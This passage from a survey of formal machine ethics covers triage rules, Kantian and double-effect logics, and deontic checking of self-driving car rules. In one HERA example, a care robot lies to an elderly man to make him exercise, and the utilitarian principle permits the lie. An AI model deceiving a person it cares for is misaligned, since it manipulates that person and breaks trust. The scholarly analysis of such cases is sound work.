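- Give it to B: 0.8 lives
- Toss a coin: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 lives

The expected-utility ought therefore favours B. Real estimates are less certain than these. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) simulates deaths under New York State's guideline and under first come, first served. Ventilators go to patients in order of arrival until none are left, and the guideline then excludes new patients with low priority. The researchers have to assume how many excluded patients would survive, so they test a range of assumptions from optimistic to pessimistic.

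The other two principles each need their own ranking of worlds. For a first-come duty, a world has value 1 if the first patient to arrive gets the ventilator and 0 otherwise, so giving it to A dominates both alternatives. For an equal-chances duty, a world has value 1 if a fair lottery decides who gets it and 0 otherwise, so tossing the coin dominates. Dominance yields a clear duty under both rankings because the doctor fully controls whether these duties are met, whereas nobody controls who responds to treatment.

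### Helping the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social arrangements by how well the worst-off people do under them. Applied to chances of survival, this standard favours tossing a coin over choosing a patient directly. A direct choice leaves one patient with no chance, while the coin gives A a 15 per cent chance of survival and B a 40 per cent chance. These chances differ even though both patients are equally likely to get the ventilator. A lottery that A wins eight times out of eleven would do more for the worst-off, because it gives both patients about a 22 per cent chance of survival, but it lowers the expected number of survivors to 0.44.

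*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) studies rules that favour the worst-off in normal times and become more utilitarian in a crisis. In its example, patients can survive without a ventilator. Suppose that one ventilator would raise the weaker patient's chance of survival from 20 to 40 per cent, or the stronger patient's from 40 to 80. Giving it to the stronger patient produces the higher average chance, 50 per cent rather than 40. Giving it to the weaker patient does more for the worst-off, since both patients then have a 40 per cent chance.

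Now suppose a hospital counts as being in crisis when welfare is below 45 per cent. If it applies the utilitarian rule for crises, welfare is 50 per cent and there is no crisis. If it applies the rule for normal times, welfare is 40 per cent and there is a crisis. Each rule produces a situation in which the hospital should have used the other.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the welfare level that determines the rule to equal the level the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v satisfies v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest, where "average" and "lowest" refer to the patients' chances of survival. This gives:

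v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

Treating the weaker patient yields 0.40 and treating the stronger yields about 0.38, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. For A and B, the formula yields about 0.13 for treating A, 0.29 for treating B and 0.24 for tossing a coin, so treating B ranks highest. Choosing either patient directly leaves the other with no chance, and the coin improves A's prospects too little to make up for the lower average.

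| Theory | What the doctor ought to do | Accepts "the ventilator ought to go to B"? |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives, by dominance | give it to either patient | no |
| Most lives, by expected value | give it to B | yes |
| Order of arrival | give it to A | no |
| Equal chances | toss the coin | no |
| Best chance for the worst-off | toss the coin | no |
| Echenique and colleagues' simplest rule | give it to B | yes |

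Four theories reject the sentence, but only order of arrival implies that the ventilator ought *not* to go to B. Dominance permits the doctor to choose B, and B can win the ventilator under the theories that favour a coin toss.

### Why worlds must record how the patient was chosen

In two possible worlds, B survives and A dies. The doctor chose B in the first, while B won a fair coin toss in the second. Although the outcome is the same, the doctor has fulfilled a duty to give both patients equal chances only in the second world.

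A ranking based only on who survives cannot make the lottery obligatory, because whichever way the coin lands, the survivors are the same as if the doctor had chosen the winner directly. Tossing the coin dominates giving the ventilator to B only if A's getting it is at least as good as B's getting it in every case, and better in some. Tossing the coin dominates giving it to A only if the reverse holds, which contradicts the first condition.

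The coin toss can never have a higher expected value than both other options, because its value is the average of theirs. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967 against the utilitarianism of John Harsanyi, whose method Baniasadi and colleagues used for their robots.

The modeller therefore needs a further statement, such as "a fair lottery chose the recipient", and a ranking that takes it into account. Stit models allow this because an agent's choices never overlap, so the world where B wins the toss is already distinct from the world where the doctor picks B.

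The ranking also has to favour following the result, so the duty must be that the winner gets the ventilator. Suppose that A wins the toss and the doctor can still give the ventilator to either A or B. The toss has already happened in every history that is still possible, so a ranking that favours only the holding of a lottery ranks both options equally.

Guidelines that allow lotteries usually restrict them to patients with similar prognoses, which would exclude A and B. But similarity is not transitive. Suppose prognoses within ten percentage points count as similar. A patient with an 80 per cent chance is then similar to one with 70, who is similar to one with 60, but the first is not similar to the third. The hospital would need another rule to decide which of these three could enter the lottery.

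History matters again if A is already on the ventilator when B arrives. The probabilities are unchanged, so moving the ventilator to B would still maximise the expected number of lives saved. Meier distinguishes comparative and non-comparative policies on withdrawing treatment. A comparative policy, which the British Medical Association accepts, allows doctors to withdraw treatment from a stable patient because someone else has a much better prognosis. A non-comparative policy allows this only if the patient's own prospects are poor enough. The guidelines of Pakistan and of Australia and New Zealand are non-comparative, and it is unclear whether a 30 per cent chance would be poor enough under them.

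A German federal law of December 2022 prioritized patients by their short-term probability of survival but forbade taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. B would therefore get the ventilator if both patients were waiting for it, but A would keep it if A were already on it. A ranking that represents the law must record who was already on the ventilator.

The Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in an order published in November 2025. The Library of Congress's article *Germany* (2025) explains that the federal government lacked the power to regulate triage, so the court did not examine the substance of the rule. The German states may pass similar rules, provided they protect disabled patients. Wright argues that a legitimate authority has to settle conflicts between legal duties, and here the court first had to decide which authority that was.

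### Comparing the German and Austrian guidelines

Formal methods can compare a hospital's chosen guideline with another. Cociancig, Lüth and Drechsler (2021), in *Modeling for Explainability*, did this for German and Austrian guidelines on intensive-care beds. They represented each guideline as a labelled transition system, a diagram in which each state is a stage in the patient's assessment and labelled steps connect the states. A step might be labelled "no necessity".

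They then looked for a bisimulation, which is a way of pairing the states of two systems. Whenever it pairs state P with state Q, two conditions must hold:

- For every step from P to some P′, there is a step with the same label from Q to some Q′, and the relation pairs P′ with Q′.
- For every step from Q to some Q′, there is a step with the same label from P to some P′, and the relation again pairs P′ with Q′.

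Two systems are bisimilar when a bisimulation pairs their starting states. This is stricter than allowing the same sequences of steps. Suppose two hospitals both assess patients and then admit or refuse them. In the first, staff can still do either after the assessment. In the second, the assessment leads either to a state that allows only admission or to one that allows only refusal. Their records could look identical, but the hospitals are not bisimilar, because neither of these states allows both of the steps available after assessment in the first hospital.

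Cociancig and colleagues paired four German states with Austrian ones, found no counterparts for the rest, and concluded that the two systems behave differently. Unpaired states are weak evidence for this, because a bisimulation may pair several states with the same one. A better reason is that one system has a step the other cannot match. In their models, German doctors assess the prospect of success before admission, whereas Austrian doctors consider whether treatment is hopeless or disproportionate only once intensive care has begun.

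The researchers also applied both sets of rules to 100 synthetic patients. The German rules initially sent 39 per cent to intensive care and the Austrian rules sent 56 per cent. These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Every patient needs intensive care and consents to it.
- The German test of prospects is equivalent to the Austrian test of hopelessness and proportionality. Both use a figure of 96 per cent, the average reported survival rate for COVID-19.
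- The German health score runs from 1 to 40, and patients above 20 go to intensive care. The Austrian score runs from 1 to 31, and patients above 15 go.
- Random numbers supply the health data, with some conversions between the two systems. For example, a German frailty score of 5 or more counts as dementia in the Austrian one.

The scoring assumption is the most damaging, because a higher score means a sicker patient. *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources* (Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the German guideline in English, lists severe illness, organ failure, serious comorbidities and frailty as signs of a poor prospect of success, which lowers a patient's priority when beds are scarce. The simulated rules therefore send patients to intensive care for features that should lower their priority in triage.

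The simulation also leaves out competition for beds. Under the German guideline, staff check whether a patient needs intensive care, has a sufficient prospect of success and consents to treatment. If beds are scarce, they then compare the patient's prospects with those of other patients. In the simulation, admission depends only on each patient's own score, so the number of free beds doesn't affect the result. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many patients either country would admit.

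Even a flawless comparison would test only whether two systems behave alike. Two hospitals that both wrongly refused every disabled patient could be bisimilar, while equally fair hospitals could fail the test because they check consent and medical need in a different order. Cociancig and colleagues accept that synthetic data cannot show whether a process is fair, but still conclude that their approach "ensures ethical decision-making". A more modest use would be to check that a hospital's software follows the required guideline.

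### Logic programs and weighted arguments

*Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (Chapman, Patil et al., 2025) describes a system that plans the evacuation of wounded soldiers. A logic program sets up the problem. Its rules first choose how to score each patient, using an injury score, for example, if the injuries are known but the vital signs are not. Other facts select the goal and the constraints. An external solver then assigns patients to vehicles and medical facilities, and the logic program turns the solution back into facts for further reasoning.

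The goal is where a moral theory enters. Under the urgency goal, each evacuated patient adds this amount to a plan's value:

1 + severity score − trip time

The severity score lies between 0 and 1. Under "reverse triage", the program replaces it with a number that is higher for patients who can return to duty sooner, which favours the lightly wounded. Changing one fact in the program switches between the two goals. A less obvious judgement in the formula is that evacuating a patient lowers the plan's value if the trip takes long enough, so the solver will leave that patient behind unless a constraint prevents it.

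One constraint does limit this, by ruling out any plan that leaves behind anyone whose severity score exceeds a chosen level. If there are too few vehicles for any plan to satisfy it, the program raises the level until one can. In effect, this drops a requirement that nobody can meet, much as the principle that "ought implies can" would require.

Chapman and colleagues tested the system on 250 scenarios, each with 25 wounded people, ten facilities and one to 25 vehicles. The data came from material designed for military exercises. They report that the system reduced casualties by an average of 35.75 per cent compared with simpler methods. Those methods assigned vehicles and facilities at random, so much of the improvement may come from better transport planning. The system has no obligation operator, and it cannot derive a duty to prefer one goal to the other.

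Argumentation systems represent the conflict between principles more directly. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, consider a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. Beneficence supports giving the medicine and autonomy supports withholding it. The program returns each as a consistent position, then weighs the facts behind them. When the risk to the patient's health has a weight of 7 and the strength of the refusal has a weight of 9, the program slightly favours withholding the medicine.

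Baldi and colleagues mention triage only as a promising future application. In the ventilator case, their method could return one position that gives the ventilator to B because B has a better prognosis, and another that gives it to A because A arrived earlier. But the hospital would have to put prognosis and arrival time on the same scale, which means deciding how many percentage points of survival an earlier arrival is worth.

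## Theories that judge maxims and intentions

A company may cut its pollution because it recognizes a duty to do so, or because it wants good publicity. The air is equally clean in both cases, so a ranking of outcomes doesn't distinguish the two decisions. Some ethical theories do, by judging the principle an agent acts on, the agent's intention, or whether the agent uses somebody merely as a means.

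A modeller could include the agent's purpose in the description of each world, but that would not be enough for Kant's theory. Kant asks what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle. No single agent can bring that about, so the world he asks about is not among the outcomes that a dominance or expected-value rule compares. Stit models also do not record whether one result of an action causes another, which matters to anyone who accepts harm as a side effect but not as a means.

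### The categorical imperative in a theorem prover

Kant called his basic moral rule the categorical imperative. Its first formulation, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws. A maxim is the principle that agents take themselves to be acting on. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added this formula as an axiom to a deontic logic in Isabelle, a program that helps users find proofs and checks every step.

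Singh builds on José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version of dyadic deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in the context B. A context is a set of worlds, and a model lists the propositions that are obligatory in each context. This makes Chisholm's hospital puzzle much easier to express. Jones, the surgeon in the puzzle, ought to tell the patient in the context where he operates and ought not to tell the patient in the context where he doesn't, so the two duties never conflict.

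Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G", and defines the rest of the theory as follows:

- Agent s *wills* the maxim when s does A in every world where C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* for s when, in every world, G is true if and only if s wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* when it is ineffective if everyone wills it.
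- The axiom states that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable.

These definitions follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if everyone acting on it would defeat its goal. On an older interpretation, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible. That works for promising, which depends on a convention, but not for killing, which would still be possible if everyone did it. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her in infancy, so she could not rely on being alive to sleep.

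The argument against false promises then runs like this:

1. The maxim is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".
2. Suppose that everyone wills it. Everyone who is short of cash then makes false promises.
3. Lenders notice this and stop lending.
4. A false promise no longer gets anyone easy money, so the maxim is ineffective.
5. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and acting on it is prohibited.

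The paper's Isabelle proof is about lying but has the same structure. It assumes that the liar's goal requires somebody to believe the lie, and that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone says.

### Eight tests and two dilemmas

To measure how faithful the system is to Kant, Singh listed eight properties that a Kantian logic should have. For each one, Isabelle searched for a proof and its companion program Nitpick searched for a countermodel. Singh ran the same tests on dyadic deontic logic without the new axiom, and on a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Kroy's central principle is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone.

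| Property | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's formula adds something to the base logic | no | yes | yes |
| One person's obligation is everyone's | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| Duties to do A and to do B amount to a duty to do both | no | no | yes |
| Acts that are impossible to universalize are prohibited | no | no | yes |
| The logic judges maxims and not bare acts | no | no | yes |
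| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit acts that do not, such as killing | no | no | yes |

The base logic fails the first test by definition. Singh also used the tests while developing the system, so its perfect score shows that the definitions meet their specification, but not that they would pass a test written later by someone else. The third property is also contentious, because anyone who thinks Sophie faces a genuine dilemma would count it as a fault.

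A larger gap is that several of the tests require prohibitions but none requires any particular act to be permissible, so a logic that prohibited too much could still do well. Singh does look at permissible acts in two dilemmas from the literature on Kant.

The first dilemma concerns jokes. Critics say that Kant's ban on lying also rules out telling a false story for fun. Korsgaard replies that a lie succeeds only if someone believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who know it is false. In the second dilemma, a murderer comes to your door looking for Sara, who is inside. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would not believe them, so the maxim seems to fail. Korsgaard points out that the murderer hides his plans and assumes you don't know them. Your maxim is therefore to lie to a liar, and he would believe you even if everyone acted on it. Singh proved in Isabelle that joking and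 lying to the murderer are both permissible.

These proofs lose their value because of how Singh defines a well-formed maxim. The definition is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it covers such maxims. But the printed definition requires the conditionals C → G and C → A to be false in every world. Both are false only where C is true and G and A are false, so a maxim is well formed only if, in every world, its circumstances hold, the agent does not do the act, and the goal does not come about.

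It follows that the agent never wills a well-formed maxim. Since not everyone wills such a maxim, the statement "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is trivially true, so every well-formed maxim is prohibited under the printed definitions.

Both permissibility proofs assume that the maxim in question is well formed, so the axiom prohibits the acts that Isabelle proved permissible. The assumptions must contradict each other, so the proofs show nothing about jokes or lies. The murderer proof uses only two of its six assumptions, that the *murderer's* maxim is well formed and that there is a murderer at the door, and neither is about the lie.

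Requiring the conditionals to fail in only one world would fit Singh's explanation better, but someone would have to check again that the axiom is consistent. The definition of "effective" would also need work. A maxim that everyone wills counts as effective only if its goal comes about in every world. "When short of food, plant beans to have something to eat" would be prohibited because of a drought in one world.

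### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* also adopts Korsgaard's interpretation, but its logic, abbreviated FULL, has separate operators for willing and causing. A maxim has the form For(φ, ψ), "do φ for purpose ψ", and includes no circumstances. The main rules are:

- Whoever wills something does not will its opposite.
- Whoever wills something also wills whatever it entails.
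- If an agent does φ for purpose ψ, then φ causes ψ.
- Whoever wills anything is alive.

A maxim is permissible if the agent can will both the maxim and the corresponding universal law without contradiction. A procedure finds the universal law by replacing the names in the maxim with variables. For example, if Karli's maxim is to make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel, the universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

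The proof against Karli needs three background facts. Someone else also wants travel money, a promise gets money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. The contradiction then arises in four steps:

1. Under the universal law, somebody makes a false promise.
2. Nobody therefore believes promises, and promising does not get anyone money.
3. Karli wills the universal law, so she also wills that her promise will not get her money.
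4. Karli wills her maxim, so she wills that her promise *will* get her money.

FULL also prohibits killing a rival candidate to get a job and keep it, because under the universal law someone who wants the job would kill Karli. A third proof concerns refusing to help anyone so as to have more leisure. Everyone needs help at some time, so Karli would not be alive if nobody helped anyone, yet she has to be alive to will anything.

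Kantians distinguish between these contradictions. The false promise and the murder defeat the maxim's own purpose, so Karli has a perfect duty never to do either. Refusing all help defeats something that every agent needs, so Karli has an imperfect duty to help some people to some extent. Unlike Singh's system, FULL can express this difference.

The background facts about promising are too strong, however, because under them a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing any promise. If there is already one liar, honest promises don't get anyone money either, so the same reasoning makes honest borrowing impermissible. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and proposes adding quantifiers such as "most" in future work.

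The definition of obligation is also odd. Doing φ for purpose ψ is obligatory when refraining from φ for purpose ψ is impermissible. The third result therefore implies that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*. That is not Kant's reason for helping people, which is a problem for a logic whose main aim is to judge acts together with their reasons.

All three proofs end in a prohibition. The paper argues only informally that some acts remain permissible, with the example of a surgeon who cuts a willing patient, Jan, to save her life. But the maxim includes no circumstances, so the universal law is that everyone who wants someone to live cuts that person. Under that law, Jan's friends and family would all cut her, and she would probably die. To get the intended verdict, the modeller would have to include Jan's consent and her need for surgery in the name of the action.

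### Treating people as means

Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative requires treating people never merely as means, but always also as ends. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) expresses this in "Kantian causal agency models". Such a model lists the available actions, their goals, their possible consequences, and whom each action or consequence affects for better or worse. Equations describe what causes what. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

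The definitions are:

- An action treats someone as an *end* when at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- On Reading 1, it treats someone as a *means* when the action, or something it causes, affects them and helps to bring about a goal.
- On Reading 2, it treats someone as a *means* when the action or any of its direct consequences affects them.

An action is permissible when everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. Alice's happiness affects her and brings about Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means on both readings. His only goal is Celia's happiness, so he does not treat Alice as an end, and the gift is impermissible even though it makes everyone better off. If Bob also aims to make Alice happy, the gift becomes permissible.

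In the trolley problem, the two readings give different verdicts on diverting the trolley from five people to one. Reading 1 permits the diversion because the one person's death does not help to save the five. Reading 2 forbids it because the death is a direct consequence of the diversion. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

In the intensive-care case, both readings forbid robot i to end H1's life support for the sake of her organs, because her death frees the organs that save the five and she gains nothing from that goal. The verdict on robot j, which delays H2's medicine, is less clear. If its goal is to save money, Reading 1 permits the delay when the model records H2's pain as a consequence, because the pain does not save any money. But if the model records the delay itself as bad for H2, Reading 1 forbids it, because the delay does save money. Reading 1's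 verdict can therefore depend on what looks like a minor choice about how to record the harm. Reading 2 forbids the delay in both models.

Neither reading obliges Bob to rescue Alice when she is drowning, since he does not use her by walking past. Bentzen and Lindner therefore add a principle that requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This still does not cover Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because a gifted artist who prefers to be lazy also has a goal that benefits him. They admit this and say they are not aiming for a correct interpretation of Kant. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, likewise describes his Isabelle model of the imperative as a personal interpretation.

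The models run in HERA, a software library for robots that can apply several ethical principles to the same case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree. In one case, a robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will end up in a junkyard unless he exercises, so he exercises and his health improves. HERA's utilitarian principle permits the lie, but its principle of double effect forbids it, because the man's false belief is bad and is the means of improving his health.

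### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect says when an action with both good and bad effects is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, list these conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set margin.
- The agent intends only good effects and no bad ones.
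- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation that makes the action necessary.

They formalize all but the last, which would require reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, combines a first-order theory of how events start and end states of affairs with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and dyadic obligation. Rules of proof, rather than possible worlds, give these operators their meaning.

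To find out whether a harm is a means, the method removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. (The printed formula removes the other statements instead, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two versions of the trolley problem, each with two people in the trolley's path. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, and the margin is 0.5. Both actions prevent two deaths and cause one, so they pass the second condition if the calculation includes deaths prevented. The modeller also gives the agent a duty to save the two people, and the program infers that the agent intends to save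 them.

Only the condition about means separates the two cases. The switch would still save the two people if no one were on the side track, but nothing would stop the trolley if there were no one to push. Switching therefore complies with the doctrine and pushing does not, which matches most people's judgements in the experiments that inspired the simulations.

The test for a means gives strange results when the same person receives both the benefit and the harm. Suppose a drug cures a patient but makes her nauseous. If we remove every statement about the patient, her cure no longer follows, so the nausea counts as a means to the cure and the doctrine forbids the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

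Lindner and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the harmful *event* causes the good one. The nausea does not cause the cure, so it is only a side effect. However, their definition can excuse too much. In one of their cases, a boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger overboard. HERA's principle of double effect permits this because the lighter load, not the passenger's death, saves the others. HERA would also permit the push if it were modelled the same way, with the person's body stopping the trolley and the death as a by-product.

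Applying either version requires knowing what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An inspector could not infer this intention from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, yet few intend to win it, because they know they probably won't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider a system impossible to verify if it reveals only its actions. An inspector could ask the system about its intentions, but would have to trust the answer.

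### Who writes the maxim?

The universal-law systems test a maxim that somebody has already formulated, so a convenient wording may change the verdict. Singh gives the example "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If every John Doe did this, people would still believe most of what they hear, so the maxim seems to pass. Singh suggests excluding morally irrelevant circumstances such as the agent's name, but concedes that this requires a way to identify the relevant ones. FULL leaves out all circumstances to prevent such tailoring, but the description of the act can be misleading too. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* notes that a murderer also "destroys a collection of cells", and a maxim in those terms might be permissible.

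Course notes from Pomona College report the Kant scholar Henry Allison's reply that the test applies to the maxims people actually have, and that nobody has one as specific as John Doe's. The notes also include the good objection that people often excuse themselves with "just this once".

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, turn a similar idea into a formal requirement. They represent an agent's principle as an "action plan" C ⇒ A, in which the agent takes the reasons C to justify the act A. The plan has to be as general as the agent's real reasons. If C ⇒ A is the agent's plan, a version with narrower reasons is not. Agent a's plan can then be ethical only if

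◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

Here ◇ means "a can rationally believe that", and P means "it is physically possible that". The agent must be able to believe that the reasons could still apply and the act could still take place if everyone adopted the plan.

Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are ever in exactly this situation, so he could get away with it even if all of them did the same. But he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children, so his real reason is that he needs to be on time. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it.

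This improves on Allison's reply because it lets us expose a tailored maxim by checking what the agent would do in similar cases. For machines, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the relevant reasons are the programmer's. Their requirement excludes maxims that are too narrow, but it does not help with "destroys a collection of cells", which is too vague.

Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Dancy raised the general objection that the categorical imperative can be used to judge maxims but gives no guidance on forming them. Sanwoolu (2025) illustrates this with an example of Dancy's. Causing someone pain is wrong unless it is a lawful punishment, and even then it is wrong if the person was unjustly convicted. Someone has to notice these facts to include them in the maxim being tested.

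Barbara Herman answers that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up. These rules draw attention to features such as pain or deceit but do not specify how much each feature matters. Sanwoolu finds little support in Kant's texts for basing such rules on the moral law. He relies instead on practical judgement, which lets agents revise a maxim as they notice relevant facts. Someone who promised $5,000 under duress might begin with the maxim "always keep promises" and end with "promises made under duress may be broken".

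Sanwoolu suggests that language models could do similar work for machines, and asked Google's Gemini about Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first proposed the maxim of using such an oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and concluded that Harry could not universalize it. When asked for alternatives, it suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he could not afford a better one, and called that maxim "trickier". Gemini can produce maxims that respond to context, but the verdict depends on which maxim is Harry's, and the question did not include his reason for using the oven.

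## Checking the obligations of autonomous systems

Engineers cannot see a car's intentions, but they can check its rules, its design and its driving. This involves three different questions:

- Are the rules consistent? They are if some model makes all of them true.
- Does the design give the car a particular obligation? Under Horty's dominance ought, the answer depends on the choices and values in the engineers' model of the car.
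- Does the car meet the obligation? That depends on what it actually does.

Whether a rule is consistent, whether it is a duty under a car's design, and whether the car fulfils that duty are separate questions. A rule can be consistent without being a duty, and a car can have a duty to give way and break it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, accordingly divide the work between the system designer, who makes sure that the car has the right obligations, and the control engineer, who then builds a controller that meets them.

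### Traffic rules as formulas

Engineers usually specify behaviour in temporal logic, where GA means that A is true now and at every later moment. Suppose they translate "the car ought to stay in its lane" as G(stay). GA implies A, so if the car leaves its lane, the formula is false, and the car has not broken any duty. They also can't add a rule for what the car should do after that, because GA and ¬A together imply every formula.

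In stit logic, the duties that apply after a violation can follow from the values assigned to histories. A car behind a slower one can stay there or overtake in the oncoming lane, at the risk of a head-on collision. Every history in which it stays is better than every history in which it pulls out, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it returns to its lane within two time steps, so it then ought to do that. The designer has to rank the ways this situation could continue, but does not have to write a separate rule for it.

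Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division. Its six rules should prevent all accidents if every car follows them. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If φ means "car i hits the car ahead", there are two natural translations:

- ⊗ᵢ¬φ: the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
- ⊗ᵢ¬[i dstit]φ: the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberatively see to a collision.

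If the car is sliding on ice and a collision is certain, ⊗ᵢ¬φ lapses because the car cannot fulfil it. The refraining version remains in force but is trivial, since nobody deliberatively sees to what is already settled. The difference matters more when the outcome is open. If no action rules out a collision, ⊗ᵢ¬φ again fails. The refraining version can still hold, but it is very weak, since it allows an action with a 99 per cent chance of a collision because that action does not guarantee one.

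Another rule is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Let p mean that car i drives through a junction and g that all the other cars give way to it. The obvious translation, ⊗ᵢ¬(p ∧ ¬g), implies that if the car is sliding into the junction and cannot stop, it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, because p is settled. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable and instead propose ⊗ᵢG(¬g → ¬p), where g now means that the car "is granted" the right of way. If that means that everyone gives way, the new formula does not help, because ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬(p ∧ ¬g).

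A better answer relies on the independence of agents. The sliding car cannot guarantee that other drivers will give way, because that is up to them, so the obligation lapses. If a designer insists that the rule hold even then, the specification is inconsistent. It also needs a second rule, since traffic would stop if nobody ever received the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make this second rule a duty of the whole group of cars.

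A third rule says that a car does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. The English wording could express either an obligation or a permission. The first formalization made it an obligation, which sometimes requires a car to force its way in. A year later, a second formalization made it a permission, so the car may keep waiting.

They also derive an undesirable consequence. RSS makes each car responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason might make the car behind it brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. Let φ now be an accident between two other cars. They read RSS as allowing car i to refrain from refraining from φ, which in Horty's logic is the same as doing it:

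[i dstit]¬[i dstit]¬[i dstit]φ ↔ [i dstit]φ

RSS would therefore allow cars to bring about accidents between others. This is a fair criticism of this narrow view of responsibility, but the formula does not fit the example. The third driver might have stopped in time, so the braking did not guarantee the accident and [i dstit]φ is false. The analysis also excludes as too vague the RSS rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Read literally, that rule would cover accidents between other cars.

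### From a design to its obligations

Designers usually model a car as an automaton, a finite set of states such as "on the highway" with actions that lead from one state to others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assign a number to each transition and combine the numbers along a run to give the run a value. For example, each number could be the time to a collision, and the value of a run could be the smallest number in it. The possible runs from a given state form a branching tree, in which each infinite run is a history with a value. The dominance ought then applies to the first moment of the tree.

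Their model-checking algorithm takes the automaton, a starting state and the content of the obligation, A. This can be a temporal formula or a statement that the car does or does not deliberatively see to one. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each action available at the start, find the highest and lowest values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest.
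3. Use an ordinary temporal-logic model checker to test whether A holds on every run that begins with one of the remaining actions. If it does, the car has the obligation.

Apart from the time needed to find the extreme values, checking time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton and to the largest number of transitions out of any state. It grows exponentially with the length of the temporal formula, which is tolerable because most rules are short.

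The printed algorithm keeps too many actions because it differs from Horty's definition in two ways. If one action is always worth 5 and another is worth between 1 and 5, the algorithm keeps the second, which the definition rules out. Like Baniasadi and colleagues' definition of "optimal", the algorithm also never compares actions case by case. It can therefore miss obligations and report false permissions, but it never reports a false obligation or misses a permission.

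Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested an existing controller for merging onto and exiting a highway. In their model, a reckless driver can hit the car in almost any state. No action can guarantee that the car avoids a collision even at the next step, so the car has no obligation to avoid one then. McNamara's promise-keeping driver lost a duty for a similar reason. The car has no obligation to see to it that no collision ever happens, even under the condition that none does. The condition limits the histories used to compare actions, but the best action must still guarantee the required outcome in all its histories.

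In a modified version of the model, a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. If yielding has a high enough weight, the car ought to avoid a collision at the next step. With different weights, it no longer has that obligation and is permitted to drive aggressively. The check shows what follows from the designer's weights, but someone still has to judge whether those weights are right.

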